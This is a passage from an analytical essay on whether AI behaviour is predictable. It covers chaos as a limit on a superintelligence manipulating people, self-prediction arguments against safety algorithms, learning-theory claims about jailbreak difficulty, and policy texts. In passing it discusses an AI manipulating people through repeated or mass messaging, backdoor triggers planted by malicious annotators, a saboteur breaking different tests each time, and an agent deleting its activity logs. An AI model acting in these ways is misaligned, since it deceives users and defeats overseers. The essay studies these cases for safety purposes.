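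Pinball is the standard example. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay replying to arguments of this kind, quotes an estimate that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision. If a player knows the position to within a thousandth of a millimetre, the error will reach a centimetre after about six collisions.

AI Impacts suggests that human brains are partly like this. Chaos among neurons typically makes their exact activity unpredictable in less than a second, so even the best possible copy of a brain would soon stop matching the original. An AI then couldn't test thousands of messages on a simulated person and send the real person the one that worked. A companion page, *Chaos in Humans* (2023), rejects as clearly false the claim that all human behaviour is unpredictable, and focuses on the weaker claim that some of it is.

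The group presents these ideas as a starting point for discussion and acknowledges that chaotic systems often have predictable statistics. In *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, the introduction to the same investigation, Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson add that the statistics of some chaotic systems change unpredictably. It is unclear how much of human behaviour has statistics that change in this way.

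*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos is common and planning requires prediction, the argument that chaos would keep a superintelligence from achieving much would also show that humans can't achieve much. Showing that a superintelligence would be little better than we are would require showing that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities in the world.

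This is a good answer to the view that chaos makes superintelligence impossible or harmless. It is less effective against AI Impacts, which claims only that performance on some tasks has a low limit. The group itself thinks humans helped by narrow AI probably could not compete with a superintelligence.

The essay's other objection is that an agent can control a chaotic system without predicting how it would move on its own. Rapid vibration, for example, can hold a double pendulum upright. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's introduction similarly points out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball in parts of the table where the flippers can still control it. Another reader, commenting on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, notes that steering away from the points where nearby paths separate doesn't require infinitely precise measurements.

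Control of this kind usually lasts only as long as the controller can keep intervening. Chaos would severely limit an AI that could send one message and then had to wait ten years, but an AI that talked to the same person every day could see what worked and adjust. An AI could also rely on contacting many people. A fraudster who sends a million messages and deceives one reader in a thousand has a thousand victims, without having predicted what any of them would do.

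The argument from chaos therefore works against plans that need a long series of exact predictions and allow no corrections. It has no bearing on whether people can predict the AI. Applying it to that question would require evidence that the AI itself is chaotic, which nobody has provided for ordinary text generation.

### Whether an AI could use its own safety test

In an EA Forum essay, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that predicting AI systems is a more basic problem than giving them the right goals, and that it may be unsolvable. As they define it, a safety algorithm has to predict whether the results will fall within an acceptable set, such as futures in which humanity survives. It doesn't have to predict every action.

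Alfonseca and colleagues (2021) base their argument on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Alfonseca and colleagues describe an AI that runs any program it receives and starts hurting people if that program stops. An algorithm that could judge the safety of every AI would have to judge this one, and would then solve the halting problem. So no such algorithm exists.

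The result assumes that the algorithm has to work for every possible program. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers build reliable calculators. They still think that a strict proof of safety is possible only for AI systems that can't run arbitrary programs. That seems too strong, because a general-purpose computer with no network hardware can run any program that fits in its memory, yet its owner can be sure that no program it runs will send an email.

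Their own argument, which they call the self-prediction argument, has two premises:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty before going through it.
2. If a safety algorithm existed for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of deliberations that affect whether it acts safely.

It follows that no such algorithm exists. The intuition behind the first premise is that a decision depends on weighing reasons, and the system making the decision can't know the result without doing the weighing. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they have no proof of this from first principles. The second premise assumes that the algorithm is simpler than the system it judges, and that an intelligent system can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself.

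They concede that the argument applies only to predictions made with certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high probability, for instance that they won't have ice cream for dinner, and an AI could presumably do the same. The argument therefore doesn't rule out an algorithm that estimates a 99.9% chance of safe behaviour. They reply that when the stakes are so high, such an estimate would need a provable margin of error, which no current method provides for systems of this kind.

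They also doubt probabilistic prediction because of the good regulator theorem, which they take to mean that a controller must have the same structure as the system it controls. If so, a controller for a superintelligence would be as complex and as dangerous as the superintelligence. But a thermostat keeps a room at 20°C without representing the weather or the number of people inside. A controller can be much simpler than the system it controls, at least when the aim is narrow.

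The second premise has a weakness even when the aim is certainty. If every decision a system could make leads to an acceptable result, we can guarantee such a result without predicting how the system will deliberate. The refund agent may be unable to foresee whether it will approve a request, but both it and its owner can be certain that it won't pay more than the cap. The self-prediction argument is more convincing for a system with broad powers, because a guarantee about that system would have to depend on what it decides.

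The second premise also doesn't apply to a copy used for replay, since the copy is exactly as complex as the original. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum anticipate such predictors and worry about a regress, because the predictor is itself an intelligent system whose safety someone has to predict. Isolating the copy reduces that problem, but a person still has to read its output, which might be persuasive.

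### When the number of mistakes is hard to calculate

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, use a result from learning theory about Littlestone's dimension to argue that unpredictability can hamper attackers. In this setting, a learner answers a series of yes-or-no questions and hears the correct answer after each one. The learner has a list of rules, one of which produces all the correct answers. Littlestone's dimension is the number of mistakes that even the best learner makes in the worst case.

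With eight possible rules, the dimension is at most three. The learner can always give the answer that most of the remaining rules support. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of those rules, leaving at most four, then two, then one.

Spelda and Stritecky treat each possible response from a language model as a rule about which tokens belong in it. When someone makes a restricted request, they count any departure from the safest response the model could give as a mistake. In 2017, Manurangsi and Rubinstein proved, under a common assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, that no algorithm can approximate Littlestone's dimension to within a constant factor in polynomial time (roughly, in time that stays manageable as the problem grows).

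Spelda and Stritecky conclude from this that neither an honest user nor an attacker can efficiently work out how many mistakes the model may make. They call this "safety symmetry" and think it favours the honest user, who at least gets a model that its developers have tested and repaired.

The theorem depends on several conditions:

- Training has made the model able to give the safe response.
- Users can only send prompts and look up whether a given token belongs to a safe response.
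- The safe responses themselves are secret.

The conclusion also follows only if the model's safe responses are a hard case. Manurangsi and Rubinstein's theorem means that no fast method works for every set of rules, but one might still work for a particular model's responses. Encryption needs a stronger kind of hardness, in which almost every randomly chosen key is difficult to break. Spelda and Stritecky don't show that real models have this protection.

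A rough upper limit is easy to calculate. By the halving argument, the best learner makes fewer than 30 mistakes if there are a billion safe responses. A developer could not work out how a real model behaves even from the exact dimension, because it describes the best possible learner. The number of mistakes also does not measure harm. An answer may be harmless even if it shares few tokens with the preferred one, and a single missing "not" could make an answer dangerous.

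The benefit against attackers is also doubtful. An attacker can send a thousand prompts and keep one that works, without calculating anything. Spelda and Stritecky accept that attacks remain possible, and claim only that steering an attack to precisely contradict the preferred safe response is computationally hard.

Their demonstrations show how much depends on keeping the safe response secret. They chose a sentence from Manurangsi and Rubinstein's paper as the safe response, then asked GPT-4o what follows from the difficulty of computing Littlestone's dimension. When they attached the paper, they correctly predicted that the answer would begin with that sentence. When they instead supplied a false hint that reversed the sentence, the model gave a wrong answer. These are single examples, but they fit the theory, which offers no protection once the safe response is known.

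Attackers can also know more than auditors about how a model will behave. For example, malicious annotators might train a model to obey harmful requests that contain a trigger word only they know. Public participation creates another difficulty, because attackers could see any preferred responses that are published. Spelda and Stritecky suggest collecting preferences publicly and then using them to generate a separate, private set of responses for training.

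In this theorem, "unpredictable" means that a particular number is hard to compute. Developers can still estimate how often a model answers restricted requests badly by sampling many answers and counting the bad ones. The theorem is a poor reason to abandon such tests, and Spelda and Stritecky use it to justify more testing.

### What policy texts ask for

*The Black Box, Unlocked*, a 2020 report on military AI by Arthur Holland Michel for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats predictability and understandability as separate qualities. This is sensible because a system can have one without the other. A landmine's mechanism is easy to understand, but nobody can say who will step on it. A target-recognition system may have a well-measured error rate in one desert even though nobody can explain how it works. A military buyer who follows UNIDIR's distinction would ask the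 developer for trials under realistic conditions and, separately, for an explanation that the people in charge can follow.

The International Committee of the Red Cross considers predictability and explainability together in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, which calls for a ban on those whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Read strictly, this covers a weapon that fails any one of the three conditions, including one whose effects can be accurately predicted but not explained. A manufacturer might argue that it covers only weapons that fail all three. A treaty that used this wording would need to specify which reading applies.

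The European Commission's 2020 *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* listed opacity and unpredictability together among the features that make rules hard to enforce. The EU AI Act that followed has separate requirements for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires them to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 15 requires them to be suitably accurate and robust, and to "perform consistently in those respects".

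The last three words require steady accuracy, which is different from giving the same answer every time. A system that samples its answers could comply if its error rate stayed low and stable, while a deterministic system could fail if slight changes in wording made it much less accurate.

Unpredictability can also affect who pays for harm. Yampolskiy quotes Bathaee, who argues that unpredictability makes the law very unlikely to deter harmful effects. This is most plausible for opacity, when a company could not have foreseen a new kind of failure, and much less plausible for randomness with a known rate. A company that knows its agent wrongly refuses one valid claim in a thousand can foresee that some customers will be harmed, even if it can't predict which ones.

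### Deterministic systems and random behaviour

A deterministic system can still be dangerous, because determinism guarantees only that the same input under the same conditions gives the same result, which may be harmful every time. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that a system whose deliberation is fully deterministic could still be unable to know the result before it finishes deliberating, although an outside observer who knew the mechanism in enough detail might be able to predict it.

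Determinism helps investigators, who can replay a failure, but it can also help attackers. If a malicious prompt works on 10% of random draws, an attacker needs about 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success, and has to start again for each further success. On a deterministic system, a prompt that works once will work every time under the same conditions, including on every identical copy, so a million phones running the same software could all fail on the same message.

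The opposite mistake is to assume that a system whose behaviour looks random can't be pursuing a goal. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a clever opponent is to choose at random, because any pattern would help the opponent. Similarly, the saboteur in the earlier example breaks a different software test each time, so evidence that an AI's failures are inconsistent doesn't rule out that it is pursuing a goal.

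Varied actions can be evidence of a goal. A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a thermostat, which keeps the temperature steady by switching the heating on and off at irregular times as the weather and the number of people in the room change. An observer who knew nothing about the mechanism could infer from this pattern that something was controlling the temperature.

Another reader objects that a pinball also takes unpredictable paths and always ends up in the same hole, although gravity isn't trying to put it there. But a pinball stops when an obstacle blocks its way, whereas a driver who finds the road to the airport closed will turn round and take another. Gravity never moves the ball uphill so that it can roll further down later.

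A tester can try this on an AI agent that deletes its activity log in most runs, by a different method each time. The tester blocks the methods used so far and runs the agent again. If the agent finds a new way to delete the log, its varied behaviour probably serves a goal. The tester should then check the prompt and the files the agent has read, because the agent may just be following an instruction to save disk space.
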